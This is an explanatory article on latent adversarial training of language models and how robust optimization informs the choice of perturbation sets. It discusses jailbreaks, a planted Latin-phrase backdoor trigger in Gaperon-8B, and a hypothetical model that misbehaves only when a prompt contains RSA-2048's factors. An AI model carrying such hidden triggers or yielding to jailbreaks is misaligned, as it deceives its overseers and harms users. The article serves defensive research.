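# Designing perturbation sets for latent adversarial training of language models

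## What is latent adversarial training, and what is a perturbation set?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep producing the desired output while its internal activity is disturbed. A search procedure, called the adversary, looks for the most damaging disturbance, and training then adjusts the network to withstand it. The adversary can choose only from the perturbation set, a collection of permitted disturbances that the developer defines before training starts.

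Most recent work applies LAT to language models in the hope of making them refuse harmful requests more reliably and removing behaviour that someone has secretly planted in them. How well this works depends heavily on the perturbation set. If the set is too restrictive, the adversary never exposes the network to the failures that matter. If it is too permissive, the adversary can scramble the network's activity so badly that the network can't give a sensible answer, and training against such scrambling can make the model less useful for ordinary tasks.

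### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as sharing a running total. Each layer reads the total for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token as

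$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

The vector $h_\ell$, for one token at one layer, is an activation, and LAT perturbs activations. Even in Gaperon-8B, a fairly small model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so an adversary can alter 409,600 numbers at a single layer for a prompt of 100 tokens. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a change made at layer 8 reaches every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

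### Why training on known attacks falls short

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds, including persuasive text, role-play, requests in languages with little training data, encoded prompts, pictures made of typed characters, and strings that look like gibberish.

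A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless one in Gaperon-8B. The model's makers planted it during the original training, with a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) as the trigger. When the phrase follows English text, the model continues in French about 99% of the time. Without the phrase, it continues in English as usual. The same mechanism could instead trigger insecure code or instructions for a crime.

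The obvious remedy is to collect bad inputs and train the model to respond properly to them. This fixes the collected inputs but can fail on others. Casper and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of shortcut learning, in which a network learns superficial features of the training attacks instead of the concept behind them. In one of their experiments, training an image classifier against small pixel changes mostly made it weaker against 18 other kinds of attack.

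A defender against backdoors may not have an input that triggers the bad behavior. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a method for removing backdoors, assumes the defender does not know whether a trigger exists, how long it is or where in the prompt it goes. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{45}$ different strings of nine tokens. Tokens are also discrete, so a program can't change one slightly and measure the effect, as it can with the brightness of a pixel.

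### From perturbed inputs to perturbed activations

Ordinary adversarial training took its standard form in image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner problem is to find, for each example, the change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ that maximizes the loss. The outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is often the set of all changes that alter no pixel by more than some limit.

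Mądry and colleagues borrowed the formulation from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that studies decisions that must hold up under uncertain conditions. In that field, $\mathcal{S}$ is called the uncertainty set. They valued the formulation because it provides a guarantee. If the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack can succeed. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

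LAT keeps this structure and moves $\delta$. Casper and colleagues cut the network in two: $f$ turns text into activations at some layer, and $g$ turns those activations into output. The perturbation goes in at the cut:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

The condition $\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$ describes the simplest perturbation set, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the activations that the prompt produced. Activations vary continuously, so they can be changed in small steps, which text does not allow. Casper and colleagues also had another reason to perturb activations, a hypothesis on which the method's success depends. Networks represent concepts more abstractly in their inner layers than in raw input, so a failure that is hard to find among all possible prompts might be easier to find among activations.

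Latent adversarial training was used on image classifiers before language models. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, perturbed the classifiers' intermediate layers, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and extended the idea of an uncertainty set from inputs to activations. They reused gradients from the previous batch of images to avoid a search that would have taken more computation. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "latent adversarial training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They found that classifiers trained to resist perturbed inputs were still vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden layers. Adversarially training those layers too raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small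 photographs, from 47.1% to 53.8%. Casper and colleagues, who also credit posts by alignment researchers from 2019 to 2022, then applied the method to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used it against specific bad behaviours, including jailbreaks and backdoors.

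LAT is meant to defend against users who can only type prompts. Casper and colleagues state that they are not considering attackers who can edit the model's activations. The perturbations stand in for attack prompts nobody has thought of yet. Any attack prompt or trigger moves the activations away from where the plain prompt would have left them, and this movement is called the induced shift. LAT should help against an unforeseen attack to the extent that the adversary has already tried a perturbation similar to the attack's induced shift.

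The stand-in is loose, because no text can produce some of the activations inside the ball. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, since training can then cover failures for which nobody has an example. But the adversary may also produce activations that no prompt will ever cause. To make that less likely, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values that occurred naturally in the same batch.

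### One training step

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, offer an unusually simple case to follow. Their training data consists of 66 short personality statements. Given "I insult people", the model should answer "I do not agree with this statement", and the adversary tries to make it agree. A step of training then runs like this:

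1. The model processes the prompt normally, which yields the unperturbed activations $f(x)$ at the chosen layers.
2. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, runs the rest of the network and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which changing $\delta$ would most quickly bring the wrong answer closer. It moves $\delta$ a little way in that direction. The weights stay as they are.
3. If $\delta$ has left the permitted set, the adversary moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In a ball of radius 6, a perturbation that has grown to length 7.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.8.
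4. After several rounds of stepping and returning, $\delta$ stays fixed and the weights change instead, so that the model gives the right answer with $\delta$ still in place.

Steps 2 and 3 together are projected gradient descent (PGD), and the return to the set is the projection. In symbols, for an adversary that is raising a loss $L$ with steps of size $\alpha$,

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta L\big)$$

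where $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ stands for "the nearest point in $\mathcal{S}$". Merzouk and colleagues run 16 rounds of PGD and follow them with four weight updates on the same batch. PGD usually finds a damaging perturbation. It does not prove that a worse one is absent.

Most recipes add a separate loss on benign data, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on harmful prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues use two versions of this loss. The first continues training the model to give good answers to ordinary requests. The second penalizes it for drifting from the original model's predictions on such requests, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They compute both versions with the perturbation switched off. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, leave it on for benign prompts in *Target-free Latent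 Safety Alignment*, so that the model must also stay helpful under perturbation. Merzouk and colleagues use no benign loss and instead stopped training at step 30, after which the model began to lose ability.

What the adversary tries to achieve also varies. An untargeted adversary only pushes the model away from the desired output $y$, by maximizing the loss on it. A targeted adversary pushes toward a specified bad output $\tilde{y}$, by minimizing the loss on that:

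$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\, L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad\quad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\, L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

Suppose the desired output is a refusal. An untargeted adversary has succeeded if the model produces gibberish, whereas a targeted one needs it to start complying. Casper and colleagues used untargeted adversaries. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combined both pressures. With $r$ for the harmful answer and $c$ for the refusal, their adversary minimizes

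$$-\log P(r \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

and the model then trains on the same expression with $r$ and $c$ swapped. The choice of target does not change which perturbations are permitted. It changes which of them the search is likely to find.

### The five choices that fix a perturbation set

To specify a perturbation set, a developer has to decide which layers and token positions the adversary may change, how to measure the size of a change, how large it may be, and whether each prompt gets its own perturbation or all prompts share one. Three methods show how widely these choices can vary.

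| Choice | Sheshadri and colleagues, against jailbreaks | Zeng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8, 16, 24 and 30 | One | One, near the input |
| Token positions | The prompt, not the answer | The last $n$ tokens | Every token |
| Distance measure | Euclidean length | None | Euclidean length |
| Radius | A separate limit for each layer | No stated limit | Exactly $\lambda$ at every token |
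| Own or shared | Each prompt has its own | One for all harmful prompts | A few directions for all harmful prompts |

Casper and colleagues tried many layers and chose to perturb a single early one, which was layer 4 of 32 in their text-generation experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, and settled on four spaced evenly through the network. They perturb only the prompt's tokens because the adversary and the model are optimized toward different answers, so the prompt is the only text the two have in common. Zeng and colleagues perturb the end of the prompt because what a model writes next depends most on the last few tokens.

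The usual distance measure is Euclidean length, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the perturbation. A limit on this length must also specify whether it applies to each token or to the whole prompt. If each of 100 tokens may move by 6, the whole perturbation can reach a length of 60, ten times what a limit of 6 on the whole prompt would allow. Casper and colleagues also tried a measure that allows larger changes to neurons whose values naturally vary more, and saw no clear difference in results.

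Merzouk and colleagues use a radius of 6, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2. The smaller radius does not necessarily give a tighter set, because the same radius can allow a large disturbance in one model or layer and a trivial one in another. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trial. Casper and colleagues admit that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and to choose on principle.

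The last choice changes the mathematics most. When every prompt has its own perturbation, the adversary maximizes each prompt's loss separately. When prompts share one, a single $\delta$ has to do for all of them, and so

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i L_i(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L_i(\delta_i)$$

with every $\delta$ drawn from the same ball. A shared perturbation can never do more total damage than separate ones. It makes for a weaker adversary, then, but possibly a more realistic one. Zeng and colleagues chose it after observing that a backdoor trigger pushed the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. In their published algorithm, which has no projection step, sharing does much of the work that a radius does elsewhere. Chen and colleagues worry that a single perturbation draws out the same kind of harmful answer over and over. Their adversary has no target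 answer, and instead learns several directions at once, rewarding each for moving the activations at a deeper layer a long way and for moving them differently from the rest.

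## What does robust optimization teach about choosing an uncertainty set?

In robust optimization, a planner must make a decision, such as how to split money among shares or how strong to build a bridge, before knowing all the facts. The planner looks for the best decision that holds up under every possibility in the uncertainty set. Much of the theory covers how that decision changes with the set's shape and size, so it is a natural guide to designing perturbation sets, although some of its best results depend on assumptions that neural networks don't meet.

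### The robust counterpart

Take a constraint $a^\top x \le b$, where $x$ is the decision and nobody knows the coefficients $a$ exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, replace it with its robust counterpart, which requires the constraint to hold for every $a$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$a^\top x \le b \;\; \text{for all } a \in \mathcal{U} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{a \in \mathcal{U}} a^\top x \le b$$

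The right side replaces what can be an infinite list of constraints on the left with a single constraint, provided we can compute the maximum. Computing that maximum is the same task as solving LAT's inner problem.

Because $a^\top x$ is linear in $a$, its maximum over the set doesn't change if the planner adds every mixture of the scenarios already in it. So a planner who protects a decision against two scenarios also protects it against every mixture of the two.

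The counterpart also treats each constraint separately, which can make it overly conservative. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two uncertain coefficients, each between 0.5 and 1.5, that always add up to 2. For each possible pair of values, some decision satisfies the constraints. But the decision must be made before the values are known, so it has to satisfy one constraint when the first coefficient is 0.5 and another when the second is 0.5. No decision does both, even though the two coefficients can never be 0.5 at the same time.

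If every prompt had to stay safe under every permitted perturbation, it would make no difference whether prompts shared one perturbation or each had their own. A shared perturbation is weaker in LAT only because LAT adds up the losses from different prompts, and one perturbation has to trade those losses off against each other.

### One score, five sets

Suppose that a model's safety score depends on two activation numbers, with weights 3 and 4, and that the model refuses a harmful request as long as the score stays above zero. A particular prompt gives a score of 6. A perturbation $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ then changes the score by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. (The weights play the part of the decision here, since training chooses them, and $\delta$ is the uncertain part.) How far the adversary can push the score down depends on the set:

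| Perturbation set | What it permits | Worst perturbation | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each number moves by up to 1 | $(-1, -1)$ | 7 |
| Euclidean ball | The perturbation has length at most 1 | $(-0.6, -0.8)$ | 5 |
| Budget of one full deviation | The sizes of the two moves add up to at most 1 | $(0, -1)$ | 4 |
| First number only | The first number moves by up to 1 | $(-1, 0)$ | 3 |
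| Ellipsoid | Half-axes of 2 and 0.5 | $(-1.90, -0.16)$ | About 6.3 |

With a score of 6, the model withstands the ball but not the box or the ellipsoid. The ball and the ellipsoid have the same area, so area is a poor guide to how demanding a set is. The drop in score depends on how far the set extends in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the ellipsoid had its long axis along the second number, which has the larger weight, the drop would be 8.1.

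The general rule is that the worst-case drop equals the set's support function,

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{S}}(w) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} w^\top \delta$$

where $w$ is the vector of weights. (For a set that isn't symmetric around zero, $-w$ takes the place of $w$.) When the set is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in some norm, the support function is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, which gives $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. For a box the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and for the diamond-shaped budget set in the table it is the largest one.

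*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, a survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), gives a version that also covers stretched sets. If the set is $\{\delta : \|M\delta\| \le \epsilon\}$ for an invertible matrix $M$, the drop is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $(M^\top)^{-1}w$. In the example, $(M^\top)^{-1}$ turns the weights $(3, 4)$ into $(6, 2)$, whose length is about 6.3. A whitened ball, which allows more movement in directions where activations vary more, is a set of this kind.

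When each token has its own perturbation limit, the largest possible drops in the score add up. Suppose two tokens each contribute to the score with weights $(3, 4)$. If each token can move a Euclidean distance of 1, the largest total drop is 10. If the two tokens share a single limit of 1, it is about 7.1. A set with separate limits is called a product set, and the box is the extreme case, with a separate limit for every coordinate.

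### From the box to the budget

Soyster proposed the box, the oldest of these sets, in 1973. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call his approach "extremely conservative" because it allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once. In the late 1990s, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and, separately, El Ghaoui and colleagues developed ellipsoidal sets, which exclude that case.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate the difference with one dollar to invest in 150 shares. The expected value after a year rises from \$1.15 for the first share to \$1.20 for the last, and the possible swing rises from about 2 cents to 29 cents. An investor who ignores uncertainty puts everything in the last share and, in their model, loses 9% half the time. With a box, the investor plans for the worst return on every share, so the whole dollar goes into the safest one, which earns about 15% on average and never less than 12.7%. With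 an ellipsoid of moderate size, the best plan is to spread the dollar equally across the shares. This earns about 17.5% on average, and in 3,600 simulated years it never earned less than 11%.

Bertsimas and Sim took another route in 2004. They kept a range for each coefficient but limited how many could deviate fully. Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets*, write the budget set as

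$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ u : u_i = \bar{u}_i + z_i \hat{u}_i,\;\; |z_i| \le 1,\;\; \sum_i |z_i| \le \Gamma \Big\}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the expected value, $\hat{u}_i$ is the largest deviation and $\Gamma$ is the budget. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives no protection, and setting $\Gamma$ to the number of coefficients gives the box. In the $(3, 4)$ example, a budget of 1.5 lets the adversary use all of the larger weight and half of the smaller, for a drop of 5.5.

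### Conservatism and the price of robustness

A decision is too conservative if it gives up a lot to guard against things that won't happen. The usual measure is the price of robustness, a term from Bertsimas and Sim. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the performance lost in the expected scenario by hedging against all the others. For a language model, the expected scenario is ordinary use with no attack.

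A robust choice can be only slightly worse than the best choice under normal conditions. Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, describe a road network in which delays can lengthen a road by up to half, with a total budget of one full delay. The shortest route has two roads, of length 31 and 64, which total 95. If the delay hits the longer road, the trip grows to 127. Another route has five shorter roads that total 97.4, but its worst case is only 110.15. Choosing it adds 2.4 units to the trip when there are no delays and saves almost 17 in the worst case.

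Now suppose the planner switches to a box, in which every road may be delayed at once. The worst case makes every route 50% longer, so the route that was shortest without delays is still the shortest, at 142.5, and the planner goes back to that two-road route. If only one road is ever delayed, the planner's worst case is now 127 instead of 110.15. The box gives a valid guarantee, but it is too pessimistic about every route to favour the one that copes well with likely delays. LAT could have the same problem if its adversary were strong enough to ruin the output whatever the weights were.

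A conservative uncertainty set can still help when the planner's model is wrong. In their survey, Bertsimas and colleagues compare portfolios of ten assets, built from 300 months of returns. With the original data, the budget set often gave up more return than necessary, while the ellipsoid came close to the exact solution of the probability problem. They then randomly changed the returns by up to 2%. The portfolios from the budget set hardly changed, and at least one robust method beat the exact solution in every case. This was a single random trial, though they say such results are typical.

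### Why the shape decides what is tractable

A problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. With linear constraints, the robust problem is tractable for almost any reasonable convex uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's principle is that it is tractable whenever there is an efficient way to test whether a point belongs to the set and, if it doesn't, to find a flat boundary separating the point from the set. Boxes and budget sets lead to another linear program, while ellipsoids lead to a second-order cone program, which is slightly more general and takes similar effort to solve.

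The worst case in a box is harder to find when the constraint is curved. With a linear score, the sign of each weight determines which way the adversary should move that coordinate. If the loss is a convex but nonlinear function of the perturbation, the worst case is still at a corner, but the signs no longer determine which one, and a box in 4,096 dimensions has $2^{4096}$ corners.

The survey shows that the shape of the uncertainty set can determine whether a robust problem is tractable. A quadratic constraint has an exact, tractable reformulation when the set is a single ellipsoid. When the set is a polyhedron, such as a box, or an intersection of several ellipsoids, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. A smaller set isn't necessarily easier to handle. Finding the route with the shortest worst-case length is NP-hard even with only two arbitrary scenarios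 for the road lengths, but with a budget set, which contains infinitely many scenarios, it takes at most n + 1 ordinary shortest-path calculations, where n is the number of roads.

### Guarantees against chance

If deviations are random and planners can accept a small probability of failure, they can use a much smaller set than the box. Suppose $n$ deviations are independent, symmetric around zero and at most 1 in absolute value. For a linear score with fixed weights $w$, an ellipsoid of radius $\Omega$ (here a Euclidean ball) gives a margin of $\Omega\|w\|$. The probability that the score drops by more than this margin is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$.

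The survey gives similar bounds for other sets. With 4,096 numbers, as in one activation of Gaperon-8B, they imply the following sizes for a failure probability of at most 0.1%:

| Set | What the planner must know | Bound on failure | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | Deviations are independent, symmetric and at most 1 | $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ | Radius of about 3.7 |
| Budget | The same | $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$ | 238 full deviations |
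| Ellipsoid | Only the mean and covariance | $1/(1+\Delta^2)$ | Radius of about 31.6 standard deviations |
| Ball around the whole box | Deviations are at most 1 | No failures | Radius of 64 |

Most of the reduction in the set's size comes from assuming that deviations are independent. Without that assumption, deviations can reinforce each other, and the radius rises from 3.7 to 31.6. Assuming independence would be risky for the numbers within an activation, because they come from the same text and the same computation.

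If every deviation is either $+1$ or $-1$, every possible outcome has length 64, so a ball of radius 3.7 contains none of them. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out the same thing for a radius of 6 and more than 36 coefficients. The smaller radius is still enough because random deviations mostly cancel. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers has a weight of 1/64, so that the weights have length 1. The score would drop by 64 if all the deviations went the wrong way, but a typical change is about 1. The ellipsoid is useful for calculating a margin for one score, but it is a very poor description of where the outcomes are.

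### Sets built from data

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) describes how to choose the shape of an uncertainty set from data when the probabilities are unknown. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The method applies a statistical test, keeps every distribution that the test does not reject, and derives an uncertainty set from those. Different tests produce different shapes, and the sets shrink as data accumulate. The guarantees cover constraints that are concave in the uncertain quantity, including linear ones.

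Cheramin and colleagues build sets more directly from past scenarios. The smallest convex set containing all the observations captures how quantities move together, which a box or a budget set can't do, but using it takes more computation as observations accumulate. They therefore use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the data vary most. Their set limits movement along the leading directions and allows none along the rest. Keeping fewer directions makes the problem easier to solve and the decision less conservative, but also less robust.

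In the $(3, 4)$ example, suppose the data vary mostly in the first number. If we keep only the direction of greatest variance, only that number may move, and the drop is 3. The discarded direction has the larger weight, so low variance in past data is weak evidence that a movement would do little harm.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, take harm into account. They use conformal prediction, which sets the size of a region from held-out cases. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the method scores how far each case fell from its prediction and uses the 95th smallest score as the radius. A new outcome then falls inside the region at least 95% of the time, provided that the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

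Uncertainty sets of many shapes can achieve the same coverage, so the method learns a shape that keeps the worst-case loss low. It then recalibrates the set's size on fresh data, because using the same data twice would make the set too small. In one illustration, three sets each cover 85% of outcomes, and the learned set is oriented away from the directions in which losses are high.

Distributionally robust optimization puts the uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. As Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, explain, the planner chooses a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible distributions and minimizes the average loss $H$ under the worst of them:

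$$\min_x \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim F}\big[H(x, \xi)\big]$$

Scarf introduced the idea in 1958 for an inventory problem in which only the mean and standard deviation of demand were known. Later versions let the mean and covariance vary within limits, or allow any distribution close enough to the observed one. For a linear score, these versions often reduce to an ordinary uncertainty set on the perturbation. The average drop in the score depends only on the mean perturbation, so letting the mean range over an ellipsoid gives the same worst case as restricting the perturbation itself to that ellipsoid, as long as no other limit further restricts the mean.

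### When an adversary picks the deviation

Probability justifies a smaller margin only if the deviation is chosen independently of the weights, but an adversary uses the weights to choose it. In the example with 4,096 equal weights, an adversary who can move each number by 1 moves all of them in the direction that lowers the score. The score drops by 64, which is 17 times the margin of 3.7. The probability bound is still correct, but it describes how rarely such a drop happens by chance and doesn't cover deviations an attacker chooses.

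The equal split of the investment likewise never came close to a loss in 3,600 simulated years. But an opponent who could push all 150 shares to the bottom of their ranges would turn its average gain of 17.5% into a loss of about 2%. The box's plan would still earn 12.7% against that opponent.

Sets built from data have the same weakness, and learning a set's shape from the decision can make it worse. Leaving out some outcomes is reasonable when they occur only 15% of the time. But if the learned shape also extends less in the directions with the highest losses, the set leaves out the cases an attacker would look for. Distributionally robust optimization does include an opponent who knows the decision, but the limits on that opponent usually come from ordinary data, and an attacker's prompts don't have to share the mean or covariance of ordinary prompts.

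For LAT, this means that the scatter of activations on normal text can't justify a radius by itself. That doesn't mean the set should be a box. Attackers can't set 4,096 activation values independently by typing text, so a box would include many shifts they can't cause. The set needs to cover the shifts that prompts can cause, including rare ones.

### Inverse robustness

The usual procedure is to choose a set, solve the problem and see what it costs. Berthold, Heller and Seidel (2022), in *The Concept of Inverse Robustness*, reverse it. The planner first decides how much loss is acceptable and then looks for the decision that covers the largest set within that limit:

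$$\max_{x,\, W} \; V(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x, u) \le f^* + c \;\;\text{and}\;\; g(x,u) \le 0 \;\;\text{for all } u \in W, \qquad \bar{u} \in W$$

$W$ is the covered set, $V$ measures its size or value, $f$ is the cost, and $g$ is any other constraint. $f^*$ is the best cost in the expected scenario $\bar{u}$, and $c$ is the acceptable loss. Because $W$ must contain $\bar{u}$, $c$ also caps the price of robustness.

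On the road network, suppose the planner will accept any trip of up to 110.15, which is 15.15 more than the shortest trip. The two-road route stays within that limit as long as its delays add up to no more than 0.47 of a full delay. The five-road route stays within it even with one full delay, so it is the better choice.

The problem always has a feasible solution if the planner may choose a set containing only the expected scenario. This is an advantage over an ordinary robust problem, which may have none, as in the example with two linked coefficients. The approach would also suit developers who know how much usefulness they can give up but don't know how to interpret a radius of 6.

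It doesn't settle which shape to use, though. In the $(3, 4)$ example with an acceptable drop of 5, the largest ball has radius 1, the largest box lets each number move by up to 0.71, and the largest budget set allows about 1.33 full deviations. Which of these is "largest" depends on $V$. If any shape is allowed, the largest set contains every perturbation that lowers the score by 5 or less. That set is unbounded and includes arbitrarily large perturbations that don't change the score. Berthold and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $V$ and the permitted shapes is not trivial, and that a bad choice can leave the problem ill-posed.

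### What does not carry over to neural networks

A network's loss is generally neither linear nor concave in the perturbation. With a linear score, safety under two shifts guarantees safety under any mixture of them, but a network can refuse under both shifts and still comply under a mixture. Training against two known shifts therefore doesn't cover their mixtures. The outer problem of choosing the weights isn't convex either, so training may settle on weights far from the best available.

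With a linear score, a developer could do without an adversary and require a margin of $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. A network also lacks this exact reformulation. For very small perturbations, the developer can use the gradient in place of the weights, and its dual norm gives a good estimate of the damage. For larger ones, the developer has to search, whether the search enforces a hard limit or penalizes size. As with PGD, the result has no guarantee.

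The standard theory also assumes that the uncertainty set doesn't depend on the decision. Demand for a product, for example, doesn't depend on the algorithm that plans the stock. Nohadani and Sharma study linear problems in which the decision does alter the set, as when a planner can pay to make one road more reliable. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even though the version with a fixed polyhedral set is easy. In *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show more precisely how the difficulty changes. With a fixed polyhedron and continuous decisions, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, but once the polyhedron depends on the decision, it becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

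In LAT, the set depends on the decision whenever training changes layers before the point where the perturbation is added. The ball is centred on the activations that the current weights produce, so it moves as they change, and the same radius can come to represent a smaller perturbation relative to the activations. Suppose that training doubles the two activation numbers in the example and halves the weights applied to them, from $(3, 4)$ to $(1.5, 2)$. Every prompt gets the same score as before, so a loss on benign data doesn't rise. But a perturbation within a ball of radius 1 can now lower the score by at most 2.5 instead of 5, so the model appears twice as robust even though it responds to every jailbreak exactly as before.

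## When does training on perturbed activations protect against real prompts?

Attackers can only type text, so robustness to perturbed activations is useful only if it carries over to prompts. The simplest reason to expect that it will is a containment argument. Cut the model at some layer into $f$ and $g$, as before. Let $x$ be a plain harmful request, $x'$ a jailbreak version of it, and $y$ a refusal. The induced shift is $s = f(x') - f(x)$. If $s$ lies in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, and the model's loss is at most $c$ for every member of the set, then

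$$L\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) = L\big(g(f(x)+s),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; c$$

If the loss is the negative log probability of refusal, a $c$ of 0.01 means the model refuses the jailbreak at least 99% of the time.

Containment is enough for protection but not always necessary, since an attack whose shift lies outside the set may still fail. In the earlier example with weights $(3, 4)$, a shift of any length in the direction $(4, -3)$ doesn't change the safety score.

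### From prompts nobody can write to activations

The idea of training on perturbed activations grew out of a worry about failures that no one can trigger during training. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives an example from alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, and nobody had factored it when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the two primes. The model can check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to write that prompt. Ordinary adversarial training would therefore miss the failure, which could still occur after training if someone published the factors.

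A good record in testing is weak evidence even without such a trick. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably $n$ times, we know nothing else about its reliability, and future uses resemble past ones. Hubinger puts the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses at

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million good trials, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is still about 50%.

Christiano's remedy was to require the adversary only to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, such as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and quotes two conditions Christiano set. It must still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exist. The first condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the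 model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

Hubinger doubted that a strict line between permitted and forbidden descriptions was the right tool, and proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come up:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha \text{ fits the input}) \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid \alpha \text{ fits the input})$$

The product is the probability that the description fits and the model fails, so it can't exceed the true probability of failure. It may be much lower if the failures have little in common. A perturbation set doesn't weight perturbations by probability, so unlikely ones inside the set count as much as likely ones, while any outside it are ignored, even those just past the boundary.

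In 2022 Adam Jermyn, whom Casper and colleagues credit along with Christiano and Hubinger, proposed letting the adversary edit activations. In the RSA-2048 example, the model's activations must somewhere represent that the factors are correct, and the adversary can turn that signal on without factoring anything. Christiano's conditions then apply to the perturbation set. If the adversary can freely rewrite the last layer's activations, it can force the model to produce any word, so no model could pass. But if it can make only tiny changes, it may be unable to turn on the signal.

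### What a ball includes and leaves out

Casper and colleagues describe attacks on activations as a relaxation of attacks on inputs. In optimization, a relaxation replaces a set that is hard to search with a larger one that is easier to search. The worst case over the larger set is at least as bad as the worst case over the original. So if a perturbation set contained every shift in activations that a prompt can induce, its worst case would be an upper limit on the damage any prompt could do.

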